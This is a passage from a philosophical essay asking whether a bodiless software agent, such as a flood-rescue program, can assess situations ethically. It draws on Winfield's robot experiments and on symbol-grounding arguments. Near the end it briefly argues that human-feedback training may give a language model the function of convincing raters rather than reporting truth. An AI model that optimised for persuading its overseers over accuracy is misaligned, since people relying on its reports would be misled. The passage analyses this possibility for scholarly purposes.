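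Winfield and his colleagues illustrate this with a person walking towards a hole while a robot stands nearby. The robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
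| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |

If all the robot's actions were equally safe for the person, it would choose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the one least dangerous for the person, even at some risk to itself. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. The rule resembles part of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

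The researchers used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. The hole was a 60 by 60 centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H, which stood in for the person, could steer round obstacles but could not detect the hole. Every half second, the engine could simulate about 30 possible actions, each for ten seconds ahead.

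In the first trial, A crossed the arena alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H headed straight for the hole. In every run, A left its path to get in H's way, and H's obstacle avoidance then turned H aside. The third trial added another stand-in, H2, and both H and H2 approached the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in about 58%, including both in 9%, and rescued neither in about 42%.

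Winfield found the reason when he watched the videos. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* recounts that A had enough time to save one robot, but it would start towards the first, detect the second and change course. The engine recalculated everything twice a second and did not store its previous decision. Most of A's successes in this trial came from chance differences in where and when the robots started, which sometimes made the engine detect one danger before the other. Winfield and his colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but chose not to because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical reasons, not engineering ones.

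These experiments are useful for the faulty-sensor reply because of how A got its information. Its own infrared sensors only helped it avoid nearby obstacles. An external tracking system located the robots by reflective markers on their "hats" and supplied their positions, and a "virtual sensor" gave A the position of the hole. The consequence engine ran on a laptop and communicated with A over a wireless network. The assessment therefore took place outside A's body, using facts that A's body had not gathered. H had a body in the same arena, with working infrared sensors, but it drove towards the hole because it had no information that the hole was there.

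A's body still mattered, since something had to block H's path. But if the laptop could have radioed H to turn, A could have stayed where it was. For that task, the laptop would have been much like the flood program, which receives facts from elsewhere and sends orders to a crew.

The experiments are limited as evidence for the reply. The researchers programmed the model of the arena in advance, so A could not respond to changes in the arena. They also did not test step 4 directly by gradually degrading A's sensing to see how its choices got worse. Winfield did tell the magazine Elektor that the method works "providing the robot can sense the world sufficiently well". This condition requires good enough information, which the tracking system supplied without being part of the robot.

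It is also debatable how far A's behaviour counts as ethical. The 2014 paper says only that the work opens a route to a "minimally ethical robot", one that an ethicist might not accept as ethical. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, describes the work as, to his knowledge, the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot, but adds that no ethical robots are yet in real-world use. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, discusses a later version that Winfield built with Dieter Vanderelst on a humanoid robot, which interrupts its ordinary task, such as delivering a package, when its engine predicts harm. Nallur calls the robot's sense of ethics extremely fragile because a small mistake in the code that assigns values to outcomes could reverse its priorities. The robot might then let someone fall even if it sensed everything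 correctly.

The third trial suggests that not all of an agent's failings come from poor information. A knew where both robots were and where they were heading, but it failed because it couldn't settle on a choice. DeBaets anticipated this kind of failure when she wrote that artificial agents might get stuck reordering their priorities while the time for action passes. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), the philosopher Colin Allen said that even an agent with perfect information could not work out all the consequences of an action in time, so moral agents need "embodied dispositions", settled tendencies to react in acceptable ways. The flood program might need such a tendency if messages from the school and the clinic kept arriving in turn. It could be as simple as a rule that the boat doesn't turn round once it is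 halfway. A lacked such a rule even though it had a body, and programmers can put one into a software agent as easily as into a robot.

### People who judge at a distance

People often assess situations they have never seen, and the law sometimes requires it. A trial judge decides what happened in a street or a kitchen from testimony, documents and photographs. In United States federal courts, a judge who has personal knowledge of the disputed facts, for example from having been at the scene, must withdraw from the case.

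Appeal courts are even further from the events, since they usually work from the written record of the trial. They also tend to defer to the trial judge on whether a witness was believable, because the trial judge watched the witness speak. Lawyers therefore recognise that the written record leaves out some useful information. They respond by limiting which questions appeal judges reopen, while still accepting that those judges can assess a case.

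Remote stroke care is a closer parallel to the flood because the decisions are urgent. A neurologist on a video link may have to advise whether a patient in a small hospital should receive a drug that dissolves clots. She can't touch the patient, so she asks a nurse to raise the patient's arm and watches whether it drifts down. She also looks at the brain scan on her own screen. If the video freezes, she has a faulty sensor, and she might ask the nurse to describe what the arm is doing. She is then relying on the nurse's eyes, as the flood program relies on the volunteer's.

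Philosophers who study testimony (what we learn from other people's word) disagree about what justifies this reliance. David Hume held in 1748 that we are entitled to believe witnesses because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that trust comes naturally, and pointed out that it is strongest in children, who have the least experience to base it on. In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody could do the checking Hume's view requires, because we learned most of the facts we would use to check a report from other reports.

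More recent philosophers disagree in a similar way. Tyler Burge argues that a hearer who understands a statement is entitled to accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to. Elizabeth Fricker holds that the hearer should also watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or doesn't know what he is talking about.

None of these accounts requires the hearer to have been present at the event. If Hume is right, the program needs a record of how often sources of each kind have been accurate. It could keep a more complete record than a person would, though it might have nothing on a volunteer who joined that evening. If Burge is right, it may believe the volunteer unless something counts against him, such as a head count that doesn't match the clinic's records, but it has to be able to recognise such evidence. Fricker's requirement is harder to meet. A person on the telephone might hear panic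 in the volunteer's voice, while the program has only his text message. DeBaets warns that artificial agents may be too literal and miss deception or body language. A human dispatcher reading the same text would miss the body language too, but she might find the wording odd.

Burge's condition that the hearer *understands* the statement matters for the embodiment objection. A theory of testimony can explain why a hearer who knows what "on oxygen" means is justified in believing that two patients are on oxygen, but it can't show that the program knows what the phrase means. The examples of the judge and the neurologist don't show this either, because both, like the dispatcher, have lived in human bodies.

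These examples also concern testimony about facts. Believing a volunteer who says that nine people are in the clinic is different from believing him when he says that they ought to go first, and philosophers disagree more about the second kind of testimony. The examples don't show whether someone who shares none of the danger can give it proper weight.

Distance can also make judgement too slow. *The Problem of Autonomous Moral Agents* gives the example of the Pathfinder robot on Mars, which had to be highly autonomous because nobody on Earth could control it in real time. This is a good reason to put the deciding agent near where its decisions take effect, but it applies equally to human controllers, and it depends on how fast the situation changes compared with how long messages take to arrive. A twenty-minute-old gauge reading may be good enough for choosing between two shelters, but it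 is useless for steering a boat round a floating tree.

### Missing sensors and sensors that fail

The comparison may still fail if a program differs in some relevant way from a robot with bad sensors. One possible difference is that a sensor can be faulty only if it ought to work. Aristotle observed in the *Categories* that we call something blind or toothless only if it lacks sight or teeth at a time when it would naturally have them. On this view, a robot with a cracked lens is like a man who has lost his sight, while the program is like a stone, which never had any sight to lose. Calling the program "badly informed" would then be as odd as calling the stone blind.

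Whether a sensor is broken or was never fitted matters for deciding if something has gone wrong with an object, but much less for deciding what an agent can find out. If one robot's camera has burnt out and an otherwise identical robot was built without one, neither gets any pictures, and both can assess the clinic equally well from the messages they receive. It would be strange if the first could be an ethical agent and the second couldn't, merely because somebody meant the first to see. The program also has sensors that are supposed to work. When mud blocks the river gauge, the gauge is faulty in the ordinary sense, and the program is as badly informed as a robot relying on it would be.

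An objector could look for a deeper difference in how sensors fail. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines the basic condition of embodiment as having sensors, effectors and a decision procedure that are part of the environment, so that the environment can alter how they work. Water can get into the robot's lens, for example, and change what it sees afterwards. Many simulated agents, by contrast, have senses that nothing in the simulated world can damage. Faults therefore matter to the comparison, because on this definition the world can damage an agent's parts only if they belong to it.

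But the gauge and the telephone masts are also in the town, so the flood can damage them and change what reaches the program. If the water rises far enough, it can also disable the relief service's computers. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* allows for intermediate cases, with living organisms at the extreme because the world can reshape nearly every part of them. The flood program would fall between the sheltered simulated agent and the organism, as someone who thinks embodiment comes in degrees would expect.

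### Moving and looking again

The robot can also improve a bad view by wiping its lens or moving along the bank to look at the clinic from the other side, whereas the program seems limited to what people send it.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) builds this into an account of perception. On the enactive view, an agent perceives by mastering sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which what it senses changes as it moves. These contingencies depend on how the agent's joints work, where its sensors are, and other features of its body, so they can't be specified without a particular body. If this is right, the robot's ability to move is part of its ability to perceive, and step 3 of the reply leaves out something important.

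*Glamour muscles* (2023) contains an argument against giving this ability so much importance. If the advantage of a body is that a machine can move around and so control which inputs it receives, then a body makes learning more efficient. It doesn't introduce a different kind of learning as long as what the machine learns still depends on kinds of input that someone specified in advance.

With the figures from the flood case, one look through the camera would be right 80% of the time, and the majority of three looks would be right 89.6% of the time if the mistakes were independent. If the crack in the lens causes the same mistake each time, three looks are no better than one, just as asking the same mistaken volunteer three times is no better than asking him once. Movement helps because it can make the looks less alike, and the program can get the same benefit by asking somebody on the other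 side of the building.

The program can also request particular observations. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, imagine an agent without a body that works on the internet with a cooperative human. The agent can ask the person questions and have her do things for it, but all the ideas must come from the agent. In the flood, the program could ask the volunteer to photograph the clinic stairs or count the oxygen cylinders. If it has a camera feed, it may be able to zoom in without asking anyone.

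Even so, the robot keeps an advantage. As it moves along the bank to look at the stairs, it may notice a second boat that nobody has mentioned. The program has to know enough to ask, or depend on a volunteer who thinks the boat is worth reporting. Ma and Narayanan treat the low bandwidth of digital environments as a practical limit, not a theoretical one, but they concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems. They also accept that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That may be true of an agent that sells software online, their own example, but it is less convincing for an agent that must guess whether a boat will tip when nine people climb into it from a window.

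None of these disadvantages makes assessment impossible. A paralysed person can't walk round a building for a better view, but she can assess what she sees and hears, and she can ask others to look for her. *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a Binary Stream System-Designation Approach* (2024) classifies an AI system with continuous access to information about its own hardware and software as embodied even if it can't move anything, "like a paralyzed human". The enactive view may still be right that an agent must move to acquire certain concepts, but that objection would concern how the agent comes to understand what it is told, and giving it better reports would not resolve it.

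### A robot with no working sensors

Suppose every sensor on the robot has failed. It receives no pictures, sound or radio messages, and it can't feel whether its arm has touched anything, so it can't assess the flood at all. An objector might conclude that bad sensing is not always a matter of degree, and that the program is like this robot, not the one with a cracked lens.

The first conclusion is partly right. An agent at zero on this scale can't judge what is happening now, though it may still be able to think. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, discusses "pure thinkers", beings that think without senses. He holds that their thoughts could have content that is true or false, grounded in the inferences they make, though he acknowledges that some philosophers would deny that such beings can think. A pure thinker might be able to work out whether it is right to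 save the many before the few, but it couldn't know that a school and a clinic had flooded. If the robot's sensors failed at midnight, it would be slightly better off than a pure thinker because it would remember how the town looked then, but its picture of the town would grow less reliable every hour.

The flood program has some information, since it receives messages and gauge readings. A chatbot without tools has much less, only the account of the person asking about the flood, but one honest account can be enough for some judgements. The information has to be good enough for the decision being made. Messages that are right half the time on a yes-or-no question are useless, even if hundreds of independent people send them, and a program with only such messages would be no better placed than the dead robot. The objector would have to show that everything software agents receive is equally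 useless. That is hard to believe, because the neurologist on the video link relies on pictures and reports that a program could also receive.

### Concepts learned before the fault

The most serious difference concerns the robot's past. A robot whose camera cracked last night may have spent years watching rivers, boats and people. It knows what the missing picture would have shown, and it can connect the message "water is at the sills" with things it has seen, just as someone who goes blind at forty still knows what red looks like. The program may never have had anything to connect the words with. If so, step 3 is false, because the program lacks more than information about tonight.

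In *Outline of a sensory-motor perspective on intrinsically moral agents*, Balkenius, Canamero and colleagues propose that an artificial agent's moral behaviour could and should rest on its own sensory and motor experience, with values that arise from its body and principles that develop as it deals with its surroundings and other agents. On this view, the difference between a robot with faulty sensors and a program without a body would matter for morality in particular, because a robot that had developed this way would keep its values when its camera broke, while the program would never have acquired them by that route.

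One answer is to compare the program with a different robot. Many robots don't learn their concepts through their own sensors. The programmers of Winfield's robot A, for example, put the hole and its danger rating into its software. Suppose a robot of this kind leaves the factory with a cracked lens. It has no more past experience of the world than the program has, yet we would still say that its camera is faulty and that it is badly informed. If the objector replies that this robot can't really assess anything either, then having a body is no longer enough, and the objection is now about learning.

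The answer counters the claim that every robot has an advantage over every program, but it doesn't establish that either machine understands what it assesses. An objector may accept that A had no idea what a hole was, and reply that calling a machine "badly informed" may be just a manner of speaking. Ma and Narayanan think that symbols need a connection to something outside themselves, but that an agent can get this by acting in a digital environment and seeing what happens. Whether that is enough for words like "drowning" depends on how concepts get their meaning, which a comparison between good and bad sensors can't settle.

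### The version of the objection that the reply answers

The faulty-sensor reply succeeds against the objection that a software agent can't be an ethical agent because it can't get good enough evidence about the human world. Evidence comes in degrees, several poor sources can be better than one fairly good one, and lacking a body doesn't always leave an absolute gap in an agent's evidence. The objector may well be right that a particular program knows too little to be trusted with a particular boat, but the same can be true of a robot or a tired human dispatcher.

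The reply has much less force against the other versions of the objection, because a cracked lens deprives the robot only of some evidence. The robot keeps its arm and whatever understanding or concern for the people in the clinic it had. To answer an objector who thinks the program lacks understanding or concern, one would have to compare the program with a robot that never knew what drowning was, or that knew and did not care, and few people would call either defect a problem with the robot's sensors.

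## Whether an agent without a body understands the descriptions it receives

In another message to the relief service, a volunteer at the clinic reports that the back room is crowded, one patient is in pain, and an old woman won't let anyone carry her to a boat in her nightdress because she would feel humiliated. Suppose the report is true and the program receives it without error. An objector can still argue that the program has received only a string of characters, and that it isn't assessing the clinic if it doesn't understand "pain" or "humiliated".

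Understanding a word involves several abilities. A person who understands "pain" uses it to refer to pain. She knows what follows from being in pain, for instance that a patient may be unable to climb down a ladder. She usually also knows what pain feels like. Because people tend to have these abilities together, someone who shows that a program lacks one may conclude, without further evidence, that it lacks them all.

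### Stahl's argument from information

In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Stahl argued that computers are not moral agents because they do not grasp the meaning of what they process.

1. To judge a situation morally, an agent needs information about the facts, the norms that apply and the likely results of acting.
2. Information is data with meaning.
3. Data have meaning only as part of a wider universe of meaning and practice, which people create by dealing with one another.
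4. To understand that universe, an agent needs, among other things, a physical existence and a "being-in-the-world".
5. Computers lack these, so they process data but not information.

Therefore computers cannot judge situations morally.

"Being-in-the-world" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the way people are involved with things and with each other before they step back to describe them.

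To give computers the best possible chance, Stahl considered only ethical theories on which moral statements can be true or false, because those theories rely most on information and least on personal qualities. A computer could add up expected benefits for a utilitarian faster than a person could. Immanuel Kant's test of whether everyone could follow a given rule is partly logical, which also suits a computer, and a lack of emotions might make it easier for a machine to be impartial. Stahl objected that these advantages don't help an agent that can't tell which facts matter.

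Stahl gave the example of pushing an old lady off the pavement into the street. He might have done it to save her from a reckless skater, because she asked him to, or to kill her by putting her in front of a lorry. It could also matter whether she got across safely, whether a bird startled him, or whether he had taken drugs. The list of such facts is endless, and Stahl held that no algorithm can determine in advance which are relevant. He wrote that people can decide because they are in the situation and help to create what is relevant by interacting.

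The example is persuasive against programs that follow a fixed list of rules, and Wiegel ran into the same trouble when he tried to list forbidden ways of killing. It is less persuasive against programs that learn from examples. A current language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and now often images, can respond to a bare report of the push by asking why it happened and whether the woman was hurt. People can also sort the facts of a situation without being in it, as a judge can when hearing about the push months later.

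Stahl based premise 4 on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use in the language. To understand a language, a computer would have to take part in using and developing it, and Stahl did not see how computers could. His doubt was reasonable in 2004, but people now ask language models questions, argue with them and borrow their phrasing, which gives these programs at least some part in how people use words.

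Stahl could answer that this isn't enough, since the end of his paper requires a computer to acquire a life-world, the shared background that lets people understand one another. To do so, it needs a body, emotions and the ability to meet others in discussion as an equal. It must also be able to learn, so that others can socialise it. He thought programmers could not write the result of this socialisation directly into a machine, because situations are too complex. He also noticed a circle in his own account, since nobody can take part in moral discussion without understanding it, or come to understand it without taking part. Learning offers a way out, as it does for children, who grow into the discussion gradually.

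Stahl's account supports the need for learning better than the need for a body. If meaning comes from a shared practice, an agent plausibly has to learn the practice from those who already have it. His stated reason for requiring a body is that, combined with the ability to learn, it would help an agent react to outside stimuli, but any sensor lets an agent do that, including a message channel. He adds that an agent socialised in this way could grasp something of other agents' life-worlds without sharing them. The flood program needs this ability, but Stahl doesn't explain how much an agent must share with people to have it. He also limits his conclusion to the computers of his time and says it would be hard to show that computers will *never* understand meaning. To show that a body is necessary, an objector needs an argument about how words first get their meaning.

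### Harnad's dictionary and Searle's room

In *The symbol grounding problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, instead of having a meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains unfamiliar symbols with more unfamiliar symbols, so the learner can keep looking them up without ever finding out what any symbol stands for.

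Harnad proposed to give symbols meaning by connecting some of them to the senses. In his scheme, a system stores patterns that resemble the sensory input it receives from objects, and it learns which features of those patterns stay the same across a category. Those features ground the category's name, which can then help define other words. For example, a system that can recognise horses and stripes could learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and then identify the first zebra it sees.

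This scheme sets a weaker requirement than the embodiment objection does. An agent needs some words connected to the senses, but it can learn the rest from descriptions, and it needn't be at the scene to use them. A laptop camera has a sensory surface, so a program could acquire some of the sense-connected words without a robot body. But a program that had only ever received text would have none of them, so the dictionary would remain a real difficulty for it.

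Ten years earlier, the philosopher John Searle had reached the more sweeping conclusion that running a program is not enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to find which characters to pass back. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program only does what he is doing in the room.

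One response, which Searle called the robot reply, is close to the embodiment objection. Its defenders granted that a computer in a room understands nothing, but said that if the computer were put inside a robot with a television camera to see with and arms and legs to act with, the robot would really understand.

Searle pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply already accepts his main point, that understanding takes more than following rules for symbols. He also imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but nobody has told him so. The sensors and effectors only give him more characters to match by shape according to the rule book, and he doesn't know that he has just seen a hamburger or raised an arm.

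If Searle is right, the robot at the landing stage understands the volunteer's message no better than the program does. If he is wrong, the most likely reason is that he looked for understanding in the wrong place. Many of his critics say that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book, work outdoors, and still understand nothing. Whoever is right, the critics' point applies as much to a program that exchanges messages as to one that moves limbs. An objector who thinks a body makes the difference must hold that Searle is right about the room but wrong about the robot, and must explain what a connection to a camera does that a connection to a message channel can't.

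### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways in the other's place. Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, and argued that nobody could work out this relation from the signals alone.

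They also expected the octopus to give itself away. It might keep up ordinary chat, but if a castaway asked how to build a catapult for coconuts, it would not know what to say, because it has never come across the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell the story without this prediction. They point out that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, so a *super*intelligent octopus should do even better. In their version, the castaways might never notice the switch, though the octopus's messages still seem to have no meaning of their own.

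The two versions support different conclusions. Bender and Koller's prediction is about what a system trained only on text can do, and experiments can test it. The later version is about whether correct answers mean anything to the system that gives them, so more correct answers would not settle it. In the flood, the original octopus would send the boat to the wrong shelter as soon as something unfamiliar happened. The undetectable octopus would send it to the right one, and an objector would have to say that it chose correctly without assessing anything.

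### Reference through other speakers

Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) offers an explanation of what the octopus seems to lack. Putnam describes an ant that crawls over sand and leaves a line that happens to resemble Winston Churchill. The ant, which has never seen Churchill, hasn't drawn him, because resemblance alone doesn't make one thing represent another. Putnam then imagines that all sentient creatures are, and always have been, brains in a vat, with a computer feeding them experiences. These brains "talk" about trees, but neither they nor anyone they have dealt with has had any contact with a tree. Putnam concludes that their word "tree" doesn't refer to trees.

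A program trained on text differs from the brains in Putnam's story because it learns from sentences by people who have encountered real trees and floods. In the story, every speaker is in the vat, so the brains could not have learned a word that refers to real trees from anyone else. Putnam had already argued in 1975 that speakers can rely on each other for what their words refer to. He wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that he still meant elms when he said "elm" because other people in his community could tell them apart.

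Putnam didn't extend this generosity to machines. *Reason, Truth and History* also considers a machine that converses well but has no sense organs and can act only by producing text. Its programmers have seen apples, so its word "apple" has some causal connection to the fruit, but Putnam thought the connection was far too weak for the word to refer to apples. If all the apples in the world disappeared, the machine would go on talking about them in the same way.

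The flood program does fairly well by this test, because its reports depend on the state of the river and the clinic. A chatbot without tools is more like Putnam's machine, since it would still describe the clinic as standing long after a flood had destroyed it. But a sailor who had been at sea for months would make the same mistake, and her word "clinic" would still refer to the clinic. Outdated information doesn't stop a word from referring if the speaker got the word from the right source. There is better reason to think this of a program that learns from people's reports than of one whose designers wrote its sentences by hand.

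Chalmers argues that his pure thinkers, who have no senses, could think about things in the world if they could also read and write. After receiving enough sentences about Barack Obama, such a being could think about Obama himself, much as a person can who knows him only from newspapers, because other speakers' use of the name connects it causally to the man. The same holds for "water". If two such beings were exactly alike inside, but one lived among people who drank H₂O and the other among people who drank a different liquid that looked the same, each would think about the liquid its own community drank.

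Chalmers's being without senses would still have an incomplete grasp of some concepts. He compares it to Mary, who in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly without fully possessing the concept. Chalmers thinks the being's grasp of concepts such as "painful" and "loud" would be incomplete in the same way, as would its grasp of bodily actions such as walking, and arguably of some concepts of space. It would have partial versions of them by deferring to speakers who know more and by knowing how these concepts relate to other ones.

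He therefore rejects the argument that language models can't think because they lack senses, but he doesn't claim that they do think. They might still be unable to think because they lack consciousness, biology or something else that thinking requires.

### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière take on a narrower question, whether anything inside a language model could be *about* the world. A language model represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so Harnad's problem returns with numbers in place of symbols. They separate five things that researchers call grounding:

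- *referential* grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about;
- *sensorimotor* grounding connects it to representations of sights, sounds and movements in the same system;
- *relational* grounding connects it to other words;
- *communicative* grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing;
- *epistemic* grounding connects it to a store of facts.

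"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding solves the problem, because other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. The same objection applies to Harnad's solution. Connecting the word "horse" to a stored picture of a horse is useful, but it doesn't explain what makes the picture a picture of a horse.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything its wearers see, hear and do from birth, and a neural network trained on millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. The network would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, so its sensorimotor grounding would be as rich as possible. Yet, like a language model, it would only have received records of other people's dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings carry far more information about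 the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

One proposal, drawn from theories of how brain states represent things, sets two conditions for reference. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have gone through a process of selection or learning that gave it the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke without fire misrepresents nothing, because smoke has no such function. But cells in the visual part of the brain evolved to respond to edges, so a cell that responds when there is no edge has misrepresented the scene.

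They argue that text satisfies the condition about information because people write in response to the world. Most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because what they say goes back through other speakers to someone who has. A language model is connected to the things it describes in the same way.

The condition about function is harder to meet. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and its success depends on what the text says, not on whether the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the model the function of getting facts right. In this stage, people rank the model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers use the rankings to train a second model to predict how people would rank any answer, then adjust the language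 model to produce answers that score well. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a flood program that reports that a flooded clinic is dry has made a mistake about the clinic, not merely produced an unlikely sentence.

The people who rank a model's answers during training reward the ones they *believe* to be true. A false answer that convinces them earns the same reward as a true one, so the training arguably gives the model the function of convincing them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system can have the function of representing something accurately and still often fail, as a prey animal does when it repeatedly mistakes a harmless noise for a predator. That explains how a model could have this function despite frequent errors, but not why training would give it this function rather than that of convincing people. Their case is stronger when somebody checks the answers against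 the world. If a relief service trained its program on past floods and scored each report against the depth that engineers later measured, the score would depend on that measurement rather than on what a rater believed.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. One of their examples is SayCan, in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The developers did not train the language model on whether the apple arrived, so the robot's contact with apples did not help the model's word "apple" refer to them. Researchers in a different project trained an agent in a simulated room to learn the name of an unfamiliar object, such as a "dax", and then to pick it up when asked. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's words refer to the objects in its virtual world, because it learned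 by succeeding and failing with them. On their account, reference depends on how the system learned, and a body helps only if the system uses it to learn.

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that they haven't solved the problem. Wolfgang Stegemann, in a comment on their Brains Blog post, objects that a thermometer's reading is connected to the temperature and a thermometer understands nothing, so more elaborate connections won't produce understanding either. This is true but doesn't contradict them, because they don't claim that a system with grounded states understands anything. The cells that represent edges, for example, don't understand edges. If their account succeeds, it shows that the flood program's word "pain" can be about pain. Experiments would have to determine whether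 the program knows enough about pain to make a sensible decision.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

People born without one of the senses provide some evidence about what language can teach. John Locke and other empiricist philosophers thought that someone born blind could learn to repeat facts about colour but could not understand colour.

In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them into groups by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the animal whose shape was the odd one out. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour.

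Kim and her colleagues tested whether blind people learn what animals look like mainly from what sighted people tell them, for instance that elephants are grey. They measured how easily sighted people could put each kind of feature into words. Colour was the easiest, but the blind and sighted groups disagreed about it most. The blind participants' mistakes suggested that they were working out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they could infer that a bat has fur from knowing that it is a mammal.

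A later experiment by Kim, Bedny and two colleagues, *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), tested people's explanations of colour as well as their knowledge of facts about it. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they gave similar reasons. The blind participants lacked some facts about colour but understood why things have the colours they do, the reverse of what Locke expected.

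These experiments are evidence against the claim that nobody can reason well about a quality they have never sensed. They don't show how much a program can learn from text, because the blind participants could touch, hear and move, and had grown up among other people. Participants who had never seen fur, for example, had probably felt it. The flood program may lack all the senses that people have.

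### How people and language models rate words

Several experiments on language models suggest that text contains a good deal of information about what things look like and where they are. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022), who gave models a few colour words with the numbers that specify each colour on a screen, then asked for the numbers for other colour words. GPT-3, the largest model they tried, was trained only on text but did well, which suggests that it had learned how colours relate to each other. It also learned to use words such as "left" and "north" in small maps made of text characters, even when the experimenters rotated the map. Jiaang Li and colleagues compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. They found that a simple mathematical mapping could convert one kind of model's representations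 into the other's, and the match improved as the models grew.

A match of this sort isn't enough for reference, because with enough ingenuity one can match almost any two collections of things. But it does show that a text-only model can learn which colours are alike without having seen any. Chalmers notes that the versions of GPT-4 with and without image input scored about the same on most standardised exams, so adding images made little difference to tasks set in words. Those exams contained few questions about physical tasks, such as how to lift a person out of a window.

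Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people and models more systematically in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used existing ratings of about 4,400 words from two groups, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. The raters had judged how pleasant, exciting and easy to picture a word's meaning is. They had also judged how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including sensations from inside the body, and how much they act on it with the hands, legs, mouth and other body parts. The researchers asked language models from OpenAI and Google to make the same judgements.

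The models' ratings were most like people's for features that don't depend on the senses or movement, such as pleasantness. They were less similar for sensory features and least similar for movement features. Models that were also trained on images gave ratings closer to people's for visual features.

This is some of the best evidence for the objector, because the gap appears where a body would be expected to help. Memorisation of the published ratings can't easily explain the pattern, since it would have helped with the ratings for movement as much as with the others. But the gap for vision also narrowed when models learned from images, which come from cameras that needn't belong to a robot. The models were older than those in use in 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed. A rating task also measures only part of what someone knows about a word. A model may give the wrong rating for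 how much "ladder" has to do with the legs and still infer that a man with a broken hip can't climb one.

### "Humiliated", "crowded" and "pain"

Few of the words in the volunteer's message are mainly about how things look. "Humiliated" concerns how other people regard someone. To judge whether the old woman has good reason to refuse, an agent needs to know who will see her, what people in the town think about being seen in nightclothes, and how much she minds. A robot's camera would show the nightdress but not the humiliation. People learn much of what they know about humiliation from stories, gossip and being told off, and a good part of that exists as text. If Stahl is right that meaning comes from taking part in social life, the program lacks something here, but the robot lacks at least as much.

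The program can divide the back room's floor area by the nine patients, but whether the room is crowded also depends on what people need to do there. A room that is comfortable for nine people at a party may be badly crowded when four of them have to lie down. Some of what the volunteer means by "crowded" is physical, such as having to step over people or being short of air. A program might leave this out and treat the word as a measure of floor area per person. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that if language models represent things, their training could lead them to divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts. The program's word "crowded" might follow how often relief workers use it when asking for help, rather than how many people can lie down. It could then give sensible answers in most floods and go wrong in one where a volunteer used the word casually. This would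 be hard to spot from a few good answers, but a relief service could test for it by changing the number of people and the wording separately.

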